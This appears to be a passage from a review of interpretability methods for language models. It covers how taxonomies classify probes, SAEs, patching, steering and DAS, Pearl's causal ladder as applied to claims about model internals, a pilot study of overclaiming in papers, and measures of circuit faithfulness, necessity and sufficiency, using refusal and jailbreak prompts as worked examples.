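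The label therefore became a poor indicator of technique. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the paper on ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in a language model. The guide put ROME itself outside mechanistic interpretability, although ROME uses activation patching. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Gradient attribution, which the label was once used to exclude, has also returned as a tool for finding circuits.

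Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers into communities by the lead authors' networks and background. This is a strange way to classify a method, but a reader who knows which community produced a result can guess which older comparisons may be missing. In 2023, for example, Yonatan Belinkov complained that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of related work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Much of the evidence for the rift between the two communities is social media posts, though, so it is hard to tell how much work they duplicated.

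The boundary has since faded, and Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, describe the separate communities as increasingly converging under the label "mechanistic." They give the label a technical meaning again by requiring that an analysis examine a model's internals and use interventions to support causal claims. By that standard, an ordinary probe is mechanistic only once someone has tested its direction by intervening on the model.

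### What a shared ancestor predicts

Technical ancestry is a good guide to what a method needs, what it costs and how it is likely to fail.

| Line | What the user needs | Main cost | Fault to check for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, SAEs, transcoders | Activations from many inputs | Training a second network | Features that never activate, or that change with the random seed |
| Input gradients, integrated gradients, attribution patching | A model that allows a backward pass | A few passes per input | Misleading scores where a small change and a large one have different effects |
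| Probes, concept vectors, steering vectors | Activations and labelled or contrasting examples; for steering, the ability to change activations | Collecting the examples | A direction that tracks something that merely accompanies the concept |

An auditor who can use a model only through a chat window can rule out all three lines. For an auditor with full access but little computing time, gradients are an obvious first choice.

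These lines of descent overlap often enough that some researchers prefer to classify methods by technique alone. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, bring together three fields that developed mostly separately. One attributes a model's output to parts of the input, another to training examples, and the third to components of the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that all three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, and differ mainly in what they apply them to.

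Perturbation is the clearest case. A researcher can cover part of an image, retrain the model without one training example, or replace one component's activation, and then measure how much the output changes. The calculation is the same in all three, but testing training examples takes more compute because the model must be retrained for each one. All three also miss interactions if they remove only one item at a time. Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for interactions by averaging an item's contribution over all possible groups of the other items. Twenty items can form more than a million groups, so users have to sample some of them.

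In each field, gradients provide estimates that take less computation. Influence functions, for example, estimate the effect of leaving out a training example without retraining, and researchers have scaled them to a language model with 52 billion parameters. TracIn, which also estimates the effect of training examples, adds up gradient products over training steps, much as integrated gradients adds up gradients between a baseline and an input.

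Zhang and colleagues use this grid of techniques and objects to look for methods that nobody has invented yet. Second-order gradients, which describe how one part changes the influence of another, were common for inputs and training data but absent from the column for components. Gilmour would probably have approved of the grid because people can use it to make predictions about methods as well as to store them.

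Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping by technique has limits. SAEs fit none of the three techniques. LIME, which explains single predictions, fits two, because it perturbs an input many times and then fits a linear model to the results. Some researchers also think the fields benefit from staying separate, since a method for valuing training data needs to be compared with other ways of choosing data, and a circuit method does not. This is a fair objection to merging the fields, but knowing their shared faults is still useful.

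Closely related methods can support different claims, which is a more serious problem for someone relying on the results. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to find a direction v for flattery, then uses the same v for steering. If the probe predicts flattery well, the researcher can conclude that flattery is decodable from the probed layer on similar inputs. If adding v makes the replies more flattering, they can conclude that adding it at this strength increases flattery on the prompts tested.

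Neither conclusion implies the other. The probe may have found a pattern that accompanies flattery but has no effect on it, in which case steering will fail. Steering may work by pushing the activations to values the model never produces by itself, so its success doesn't show that ordinary flattery depends on v. The two methods are next to each other in the family tree and use the same direction, but only the steering experiment shows what happens when you change the model.

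### Sorting by the mediator and the search

Mueller and colleagues organise the field by what researchers study inside the model. Their basic concept is the mediator, something that lies on the causal path between an input and an output. A researcher measures a mediator's indirect effect by changing it and seeing how the output changes:

indirect effect = m(normal run) − m(run with the mediator set to another value)

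If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.3 after someone replaces the output of one attention head, the head's indirect effect is 0.6 for that prompt and replacement.

Almost any part of a network can serve as a mediator, and each choice has drawbacks.

| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer | There are few, so even slow methods can test them all | Holds many kinds of information at once |
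| Attention head | Often captures relations between words | Usually has several roles, and other heads may compensate for its removal |
| Neuron | The smallest unit that is already part of the model | Often responds to unrelated concepts |
| Group of neurons | Can capture a concept that several neurons share | n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups |
| Direction or subspace | Can correspond to a single concept even if no neuron does | Someone has to train an extra tool to find it |
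| Non-linear structure | Can capture concepts such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle | Few methods can search for it |

The second part of the scheme is the search method, which depends partly on the mediator. A model has a finite number of layers, heads and neurons, so a researcher can test each one. This exhaustive search requires no theory of how the model works, but the number of runs grows with the number of candidates. Attribution patching is a substitute that takes less compute, but Mueller and colleagues call it "technically not causal" because a gradient only estimates the effect of changing the mediator.

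There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to find promising ones by optimisation. A supervised search uses labels or a hypothesis about the model. Unsupervised searches, such as training an SAE, produce a large set of candidates that researchers interpret afterwards. Research on a model trained on the board game Othello illustrates the risk of starting with a hypothesis. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for a representation of black and white pieces, which is how a person would describe the board. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model represents "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so its representation of each piece switches every turn.

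Mueller and colleagues use the scheme to advise researchers on which method to choose. To find where something happens, they recommend an exhaustive search over layers or components. A researcher with a definite idea of how the model does a task can test it with a supervised search over subspaces. For a researcher with no such idea but plenty of computing power, they suggest an unsupervised search over directions. They also cite an experiment in which removing SAE features was significantly more effective than removing neurons, although there was little evidence about which mediators work best for other purposes.

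A "mediator" in this terminology may not mediate anything. An SAE finds directions that reconstruct activations well, but the model may not use some of them, so SAE features are only candidate mediators until someone measures their indirect effects. Software may also influence which objects researchers study. Mueller and colleagues point out that TransformerLens, a popular toolkit, makes it easiest to study layers, heads and neurons, while other libraries make it easier to work with arbitrary subspaces.

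### The usual divisions in explainable AI

Explainable AI is the broader field that also covers decision trees, medical risk scores and other models outside language. Its surveys usually classify methods by a few simple contrasts. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) reviewed more than 50 of these surveys in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* and combined their categories. They call what is being explained the explanandum, or object of explanation, and usually mean a whole model. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why a model classified a particular picture as a car, while a global explanation describes the logic of the whole model.

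Another contrast is between models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc methods, which people apply after training. A small decision tree is interpretable by design because a person can read its rules. Post-hoc methods are model-agnostic if they need only inputs and outputs, or model-specific if they use the model's internals. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* presents these divisions but warns that they are blurred. In linear regression, for instance, you can multiply each input by its coefficient and subtract the average of this product. This calculation uses the coefficients of an interpretable model, but the results are Shapley values, which people usually consider post-hoc and model-agnostic.

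For an alignment audit, the divisions have a more basic weakness. Gradient saliency, probes, steering vectors, activation patching, ablation, SAEs and circuit discovery all work on finished models and use their internals, so they are all post-hoc and model-specific. Two of the three contrasts therefore don't separate these methods, though they may help a bank choose between a decision tree and a neural network.

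The survey by Barez and colleagues makes finer distinctions, first dividing interpretability into behavioural tests, input attribution, concept-based methods and mechanistic methods. Later chapters deal with features, circuits, intermediate representations, the course of training and the influence of training data, and a separate framework covers how to evaluate the results. The survey is organised mostly by object. Work on training data does not meet its definition of "mechanistic", but Barez and colleagues include it because researchers increasingly combine it with the study of internals.

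The chapters also overlap. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict the token that followed it. Induction heads appear as a case study under features, circuits and training. This makes sense in a survey, because researchers can study what the heads respond to, how they work together and when they form. But a reader who knows only that a finding is about induction heads can't tell which of these it concerns.

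### Methods that land in several classes

There are so many taxonomies that some people have begun to study them. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy. Some taxonomies group methods by how they extract information from a model, for example by perturbing inputs. Others group them by the result, such as a ranking of features or a simpler substitute model. A third kind uses separate dimensions, such as whether an explanation is local or global, and a fourth mixes all of these.

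The papers often classify the same method differently. One classified integrated gradients as a gradient method and DeepLIFT, a related attribution method, as a perturbation method. Another classified integrated gradients as a perturbation method and grouped DeepLIFT with methods that use the network's structure. Integrated gradients computes gradients on a series of altered inputs, which may explain why the papers classified it differently. Different papers classified LIME as a substitute model, as "explanation by simplification" and as a measure of feature importance. The first two names refer to the same category, so this disagreement was partly about wording.

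Speith's main remedy is a combined taxonomy with separate dimensions for properties such as how a method works, what it produces, its scope and its output format. A method can have more than one entry in a dimension, so LIME can be classified as both a substitute model and a measure of feature importance. Speith also proposes a searchable database and a decision tree for choosing a method.

Søgaard (2022), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed ten taxonomies and argued that every dimension beyond local or global led to inconsistency or redundancy. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of those were classified differently from one to another. The sample is very small, but this is a bad result for categories meant mainly to give people a common vocabulary.

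A dimension is redundant if another one already determines the answer. For example, a taxonomy that classifies methods as post-hoc or built into the model, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global has eight classes. Two of them, the local and global classes for built-in model-agnostic methods, must stay empty because model-agnostic methods are always post-hoc. A dimension is inconsistent if its options don't exclude each other. Some taxonomies separate methods that produce a summary of feature importance from methods that produce an interpretable model, but LIME does both, because it produces a linear model whose coefficients are the summary.

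Søgaard also objects to the division between built-in and post-hoc methods. For a method that explains one prediction, "post-hoc" means after the prediction, but for a probe it means after training. If someone trains a probe during the last stage of the model's training, it is unclear whether the probe is built-in or post-hoc.

Søgaard's replacement has two dimensions. A method is global if it fits parameters to a sample of data, and local otherwise. It is backward if it sends gradients or similar signals back through the network, and forward otherwise. Probes are therefore global and forward, while integrated gradients is local and backward. These rules are easier to apply, and Søgaard uses them to derive conclusions about whole classes of methods. One is that local methods cannot be unfaithful, because they have no fitted parameters to fit badly. This seems to depend on a very narrow definition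 of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some saliency methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, and most people would call a saliency map produced by such a method unfaithful. Søgaard would say that the user had misinterpreted the map, but that does little to help the user decide whether to believe it.

Speith's multiple entries deal well with methods like LIME, and Søgaard's stricter rules would probably improve agreement. But methods in the same class could still support different kinds of claims, even in Mueller and colleagues' more detailed scheme. That scheme, for example, classes both a linear probe and distributed alignment search (DAS) as supervised searches over directions or subspaces.

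Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it starts by adding the first two and storing their sum. If a linear probe on one layer accurately predicts that sum, the sum is decodable from that layer.

DAS looks for a subspace that behaves like the stored total when changed. The researcher runs the model on 2 + 4 + 3 and on 1 + 7 + 6, then copies a candidate subspace from the second run into the first. If the subspace holds the total of the first two numbers, the model should add 8 and 3 and answer 11, which is not the correct answer to either problem. DAS adjusts the subspace until swaps like this give the predicted answers as often as possible, and the researcher then tests it on new pairs of sums. Success supports the claim that changing this subspace changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts, at least for sums like those tested. The probe could be perfectly accurate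 at the same layer even if none of these swaps changed the model's answer.

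## Identifying the kind of causal evidence a method gives

A linear probe and distributed alignment search (DAS) can examine the same layer for the same concept, but only DAS changes the model's activations and observes the effect. Classifying methods by their guarantees starts with this difference. It is usually described using the causal ladder, which Judea Pearl explained to machine learning researchers in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The ladder's three rungs are association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining).

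Pearl illustrates seeing with the observation that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates doing with the question of whether an aspirin will cure your headache. An example of imagining is asking whether yesterday's headache would have gone away without the aspirin you took.

### The three rungs and their formulas

Let h be the activations of one layer and y the model's output, which for simplicity is either a refusal or an answer. Association concerns

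p(y | h),

the probability of y in runs where the activations happened to be h. Intervention concerns

p(y | do(h)),

the probability of y when a researcher sets the activations to h, whatever they would otherwise have been. A counterfactual concerns a single run that has already taken place. If the model received the prompt x₀, the quantity is

y_{h←h′}(x₀),

the output it would have produced on that occasion if the activations had been h′ instead.

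Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 200 test prompts. The model refuses 90 of those 100 prompts and 10 of the others, so p(refusal | active) is 0.9, compared with 0.5 overall. Refusal might depend on the feature, or an earlier layer might detect harmful requests and then activate the feature and trigger refusal by separate routes. A researcher can test this by switching the feature on for all 200 prompts. If refusal depends on the feature alone, the model should refuse about 180 of them. If the feature is only a by-product, it should still refuse 100. Both explanations fit the original observations, but p(refusal | do(active)) is 0.9 under the first and 0.5 under the second.

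An average effect doesn't show what happened to individual prompts. If refusals rise from 100 to 140, 40 prompts may have changed from answer to refusal, or 60 may have changed that way while 20 others changed from refusal to answer. You need the effect on the individual prompt to know whether the feature would have stopped a particular jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.

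*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the ladder. The main consequence for interpretability is that you generally can't use evidence from one rung to answer questions on a higher one without added assumptions.

### What each rung supports in the case of refusal

Joshi and colleagues illustrate all three rungs with one behaviour, refusal. A researcher first collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused, and checks whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer. As with the sentiment probe, this doesn't show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

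Next, the researcher replaces the layer's activations with a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the refusal rate with the normal rate. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the same change would work against new jailbreaks, or that this is the only refusal mechanism, since interventions elsewhere might work equally well.

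For the third rung, the researcher takes one prompt that jailbroke the model and asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. A correct answer supports a conclusion only about that run.

Pearl's procedure for counterfactual questions has three steps. You infer the background conditions behind what you observed (abduction), change the variable of interest (action), and work out the result with the background conditions held fixed (prediction). For example, to judge whether a dead patient would have survived on another drug, a doctor first has to estimate unmeasured facts about the patient's health. Joshi and colleagues think that standard activation patching performs only the second step, and that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are therefore about interventions.

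### Stating the estimand

The rung identifies the kind of question being asked, and the estimand is the exact quantity that would answer it. "This head matters for refusal" could refer to the accuracy of a probe on the head's output, the average change in refusals after someone ablates the head, or the share of prompts on which ablation reverses the decision. The first quantity is on a different rung from the other two. The other two can also differ a lot from each other, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

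Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to write common interpretability scores as estimands. For activation patching from a clean run into a corrupted one, the recovery score is

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

If the model's score for the right answer is 4 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 3 after patching, recovery is 4/5, or 80%. The estimand is the average recovery over stated distributions of prompts and interventions. Changing either distribution changes the claim. In another of Asiaee's examples, the tester swaps a random selection of internal variables between two runs. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a mild test of an explanation, and swapping each with probability 0.5 is a much more severe one, so a score from one test doesn't carry over to the other.

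An estimand also makes it possible to say how many tests are enough. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of independent tests n satisfies

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Getting within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence takes 738 tests, but only if the researcher chooses that number beforehand. Researchers often check results as they come in and stop once they look convincing, which makes them more likely to report a chance result. Asiaee therefore proposes wider intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. For circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, these intervals showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

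### Where the main methods belong

*Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) sorted interpretability with Pearl's ladder before Joshi and colleagues did, proposing statistical, interventional and counterfactual levels. Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023) then built a taxonomy on the causal hierarchy in *What's Your Use Case?* They thought people may be unable or unwilling to work out a full mechanistic account of a model, let alone evaluate one, so they split the goal of mechanistic interpretability into smaller claims, each with its own method of evaluation. This is very close to sorting by guarantee, since they started from the claim and asked what would test it.

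An experiment's place in the table depends first on whether the researchers changed anything or only recorded what the model did. If they made a change, it also depends on whether their conclusion is about an average or about one particular run. The table mostly follows the placements of Joshi and colleagues.

| Methods | Usual rung | What they estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Association | How accurately a label can be predicted from activations |
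| SAEs | Association | How well a few features at a time reconstruct the activations |
| Written descriptions of features | Association | How well the description predicts when the feature is active |
| Gradient saliency, integrated gradients, LIME | Association (debatable) | How sensitive one output is to each part of the input |
| Activation patching, ablation, circuit discovery | Intervention | How much the output changes when someone replaces or removes components |
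| Steering vectors | Intervention | How the output varies with the strength of the added vector |
| Weight editing, such as ROME | Intervention | How behaviour changes after the edit |
| DAS | Intervention | How often swapping a subspace gives the answer the hypothesis predicts |

The fourth row is debatable. Joshi and colleagues count a change to the prompt as an intervention elsewhere in their paper, and the methods in that row all measure the effects of tiny or artificial changes to the input. It would be more informative to record them as evidence about such changes, so that readers know the doubt is whether larger, more natural changes would have the same effect.

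These placements describe typical uses. An SAE gives associational evidence when researchers only record when its features are active, and interventional evidence when they suppress a feature and measure the output. A mathematical guarantee doesn't change the rung. For example, sparse shift autoencoders, a variant trained on pairs of inputs that differ in several concepts, come with a proof that their features are unique up to order and scale under certain assumptions. The proof covers which features the method recovers, but researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model computes with them.

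### A pilot study of how papers word their claims

In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues gave two ratings to each of 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. The method rung recorded what the experiment could establish, and the claim rung recorded what the sentence seemed to assert, judging mainly by its verbs. "Correlates with" and "is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as the third rung. The gap is the claim rung minus the method rung, or zero if the wording was weaker than the method. For example, training a probe and then writing that the model "encodes" a concept gives a gap of two.

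Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims and two rungs for 12.4%. Gaps were about as common in abstracts as in the rest of the papers (53.3% and 52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. When Joshi and colleagues used a more lenient coding that removed 12 gaps that depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%.

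| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Knowledge localisation | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluation and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied and production | 7 | 35% |

Applied papers may do better because they usually report how well a system performs and have less reason to describe a mechanism. The ranking is tentative because it includes only seven applied papers and three on knowledge localisation.

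Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and rated the claims, while people defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples that guided the ratings, and organised a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of these, 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated all 186 claims using the same written rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. It was 0.66 for the method rung and 0.56 for the claim rung. Only the method rung reached 0.6, the threshold they had set in advance for substantial agreement. All seven models agreed on the method rung for 69.9% of claims but on the claim rung for only 34.4%, which suggests that it is easier to agree on what an experiment did than on what a word like "encodes" means.

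The disagreement has a large effect on the main result, the share of claims with a gap, which ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% with Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims when it worked from a single fixed prompt, almost 12 percentage points below the original, more interactive annotation. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because all the models probably learned the field's usual wording from the same papers. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison a consistency check. They report no figure for agreement between the models and human raters.

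The results depend on the coding rules as much as on the raters. In the original annotation, 36 of the 186 claims relied on rung-one methods and the other 150 on rung-two methods. No method reached the third rung, so every claim with a third-rung verb automatically had a gap. But Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A claim that followed the checklist and used "encodes" for a probing result would have received the largest possible gap in the study.

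Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to treat the result as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The study rated claims by how a reader could interpret them, regardless of what the writers meant. A claim that a layer "may encode" something received the same rung as a claim that it does, and the rating for "the circuit" in an abstract did not change if the paper later said that other circuits might exist. One paper with a gap had described a learned algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, and several groups have since replicated its findings. The study is therefore good evidence that the wording of a claim is an unreliable guide to its support, but weak evidence about exactly how often the two differ.

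A smaller audit with human coders supports a similar conclusion, although its target was different. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, searched ten papers for a section on the assumptions that a causal conclusion needs and found none. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found none. Many of the papers instead offered scores, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for causal claims. Here too, the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

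### Rerunning the same computation

There is a serious objection to the claim that patching cannot answer counterfactual questions. Counterfactuals are hard in medicine because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it under identical conditions. But a neural network's weights are fixed and its input is known, so a researcher can repeat a run with only one activation changed and observe the result.

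Asiaee describes a network as a causal model, which has exogenous variables that come from outside and equations that determine everything else. In an ordinary network, only the input comes from outside, so once you know it, there are no hidden background conditions to infer. Pearl's first step, inferring those conditions, is trivial, and rerunning the network with the changed activation completes the other two. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) states more generally that a fully specified causal model determines the answers on all three rungs. Atticus Geiger and colleagues likewise describe a model's low-level details as "known, but opaque" in *Causal Abstraction* (2025).

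The objection therefore holds for raw activations. If someone patches the Colosseum activations into the Eiffel Tower run and the model's top answer becomes "Rome", then "Rome" is what the top answer would have been in that run with those activations. Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual output as the result of an intervention with all other external factors held fixed, and this experiment meets their definition. They also list when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning as an open problem, so their position is less firm than their verdict on patching suggests. Researchers could often support third-rung claims about activations just by reporting their results for each prompt.

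Random sampling complicates this. After a language model scores the possible next tokens, software usually picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that this randomness is part of the background conditions, so it has to stay the same when you ask what a model would have written. They describe sampling as adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it.

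Suppose "Sorry" has a score of 2.0 and "Sure" has 1.5, and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the reply begins with "Sure". A researcher then patches the model so that the score of "Sorry" rises to 2.5. With the same random numbers, the totals are 2.6 and 2.4, so the reply would have begun with "Sorry". Sampling again with new random numbers would instead measure how likely each reply is after the patch.

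*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this idea by recording the random numbers and reusing them after a change to the model's input. If nobody recorded the numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues can infer which values are compatible with the text, but this gives a range of possible counterfactual replies, and the result depends on how they model the sampling. Suppose two programs each refuse a certain prompt half the time, both before and after a patch. Each draws a random number between 0 and 1. The first refuses if the number is below 0.5, with or without the patch. The second refuses below 0.5 without the patch and above 0.5 with it. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the programs, but for any given random number, the patch changes the outcome in the second program and not in the first. An auditor investigating a logged incident would therefore want a record of the sampling as well as the prompt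 and the weights.

Ravfogel and colleagues compared original texts with their counterfactual versions and found that common interventions changed more than intended. For example, interventions aimed at gender also altered unrelated sentences.

Counterfactual questions about human-level concepts are also a problem, because they don't specify which activations to change. To test whether a model would have refused if it had recognised that a request was harmful, one researcher might add a "harmfulness" direction, another might copy the activations from an obviously harmful request, and a third might set a single SAE feature to its highest observed value. Each experiment shows exactly what the model would have done under that change to its activations, but the three results could differ.

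The blog post *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* argues that causal inference can't settle such choices, because its methods start only after someone has defined the variables. In an example it borrows from epidemiology, you can't sensibly ask whether obesity causes death until you say how a person's weight would change, because surgery, exercise and illness differ in their effects besides changing weight. For language models, the post recommends describing each concept in plain language, having people check many examples by hand, and publishing the procedure. Other people could then see and dispute the choice of variables, though it still wouldn't be objective.

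Vague concepts cause problems on every rung, not only the third. "Increasing honesty makes the model admit mistakes" is an ordinary claim about intervention, but it too depends on what someone did to the activations and why they called it honesty. Counterfactuals can also be hard for raw activations. They are straightforward when the input and any random numbers are known, but they depend on a model of sampling when the random numbers are missing.

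Even an exact counterfactual can mislead a researcher looking for causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses two ways this happens. If two components are each enough to produce a refusal, removing only one doesn't stop the refusal, so a researcher who tests them separately may miss both. Counterfactual dependence also doesn't always pass along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

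Mueller found a related gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature for succession but nothing that explained what activated it, because the search had kept only components with a large effect on the final output. Mueller repeated the search with the succession feature as the target and found earlier features that responded to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, then to increasing sequences.

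### What counts as third-rung evidence

Joshi and colleagues classify causal scrubbing inconsistently. The method replaces activations with ones from other inputs that are equivalent under a given hypothesis, and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Their codebook and table of example questions both list it as a third-rung method, but in the text they cite it among methods that manipulate internal states and support claims about intervention.

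The text seems right, because by its own test third-rung evidence concerns a specific run, whereas causal scrubbing normally reports average performance over many replacements. Causal scrubbing can be a much more demanding test than patching one head, because it checks a whole hypothesis, but that alone does not put it on the third rung. Asiaee also calls causal scrubbing a borderline case, though for a different reason. Depending on the score, it can measure either how well a simplified explanation matches the model or how much selected components contribute. The inconsistency did not affect the pilot study's main result, because no claim in it received a third-rung method rating.

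DAS causes similar confusion. The codebook puts DAS swaps on the second rung, and an appendix explains that they test a pattern across pairs of inputs and don't follow Pearl's three steps. The checklist nevertheless gives such swaps as an example of counterfactual evidence.

Uniqueness is a more important case. In the codebook, "the circuit" counts as third-rung language because it implies that no other circuit would do. But you could know exactly what would have happened in every run if one circuit had been removed, and still not know whether another circuit could produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues accept this elsewhere in their paper, where they say that the mismatch between finding a circuit and finding the only one isn't about rungs. In a guarantee record, that mismatch belongs under rival explanations, which is a separate entry from a gap between rungs.

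The word "counterfactual" has several meanings. Mueller applies it to any activation that a component would not naturally have on a given input, which includes every ordinary ablation. Joshi and colleagues, in one version of their abstract, equate counterfactuals with "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples", which concerns the inputs a claim covers. It is therefore safer to write down what the researchers did than to name only a rung. An entry such as "replaced one head's output on 500 prompts and reported the average change in refusals" shows that the evidence comes from intervention, and it stays informative to readers who draw the boundaries of the ladder differently.

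## Measuring how closely an explanation matches the model

Explanations tested with the same kind of causal experiment can differ in how well they fit the model. For example, two teams might each identify ten attention heads as the circuit for a task and test them by ablating everything else. One team's heads might reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour, and the other's only half. The closeness-of-match entry in a guarantee record contains the share of behaviour reproduced. It also needs to specify which test was used, because different tests of the same circuit can give very different numbers.

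One early check, published by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, was very lenient. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and looked at whether the saliency maps changed. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are gone. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, hardly changed when the upper layers became random, because they mostly showed edges in the photograph. A map that passes this check depends on the weights in some way, but the check doesn't measure how closely the map matches what the network computes.

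### Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest

To test a circuit, researchers usually leave its components running normally, replace the activations of all other components, and compare the output with the full model's. A common task for this test is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary".

The tester patches every component outside the circuit with its activations from a similar prompt that has a different answer. The result is m, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", averaged over many prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

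faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that the tester has patched every component. If m is 3 for the full model, −1 for nothing and 2.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9.

The score can exceed 1. Some components push against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out might raise m to 3.8, which gives a faithfulness of 1.2. This circuit does the task better than the model does, but it matches the model less closely than the circuit that scored 0.9, because its score is further from 1.

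### Necessity and sufficiency

High faithfulness shows that a circuit is roughly sufficient for the behaviour, but the model may not need it. To test necessity, the tester ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running. Barez and colleagues define the two scores as

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything else ablated) / (normal performance).

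If a model has two components that can each produce a refusal, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. An auditor who saw only the sufficiency score might expect that removing one component would stop the model from refusing.

GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) contains "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that become active when someone ablates the name movers. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of only 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which makes the backups look more important. It then repeats the measurement while holding various later components at their normal values so that they can't compensate. This gives 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The first measurement is more useful for disabling the behaviour, and the second for learning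 what normally produces it.

A component can also be necessary for a task only because the model needs it for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this by comparing the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of five other tasks. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, one discovery method produced a difference of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, so these circuits were much more specific to their tasks.

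The weakness of the neuron circuits was instead that they changed from prompt to prompt. The study extracted a circuit for each prompt and collected the units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. These shared units typically made up 89% of a single prompt's circuit when the units were whole components, but only 4% when they were neurons. Someone who reads about "the circuit for addition" therefore needs to know which units the researchers used. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

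### Interchange interventions

Ablation can show that a component matters, but not what it stores. Researchers test what it stores with interchange interventions, the swaps that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses. Atticus Geiger and colleagues built the theory of causal abstraction around these swaps. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if swapping a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as swapping the matching part of the network. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Stanford AI Lab describes a graded score called interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

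Mueller and colleagues use the hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Replacing the first problem's carry with the second's changes the algorithm's result from 42 to 32. The tester then copies the features that supposedly hold the carry from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the model also outputs 32, the swap counts as a match.

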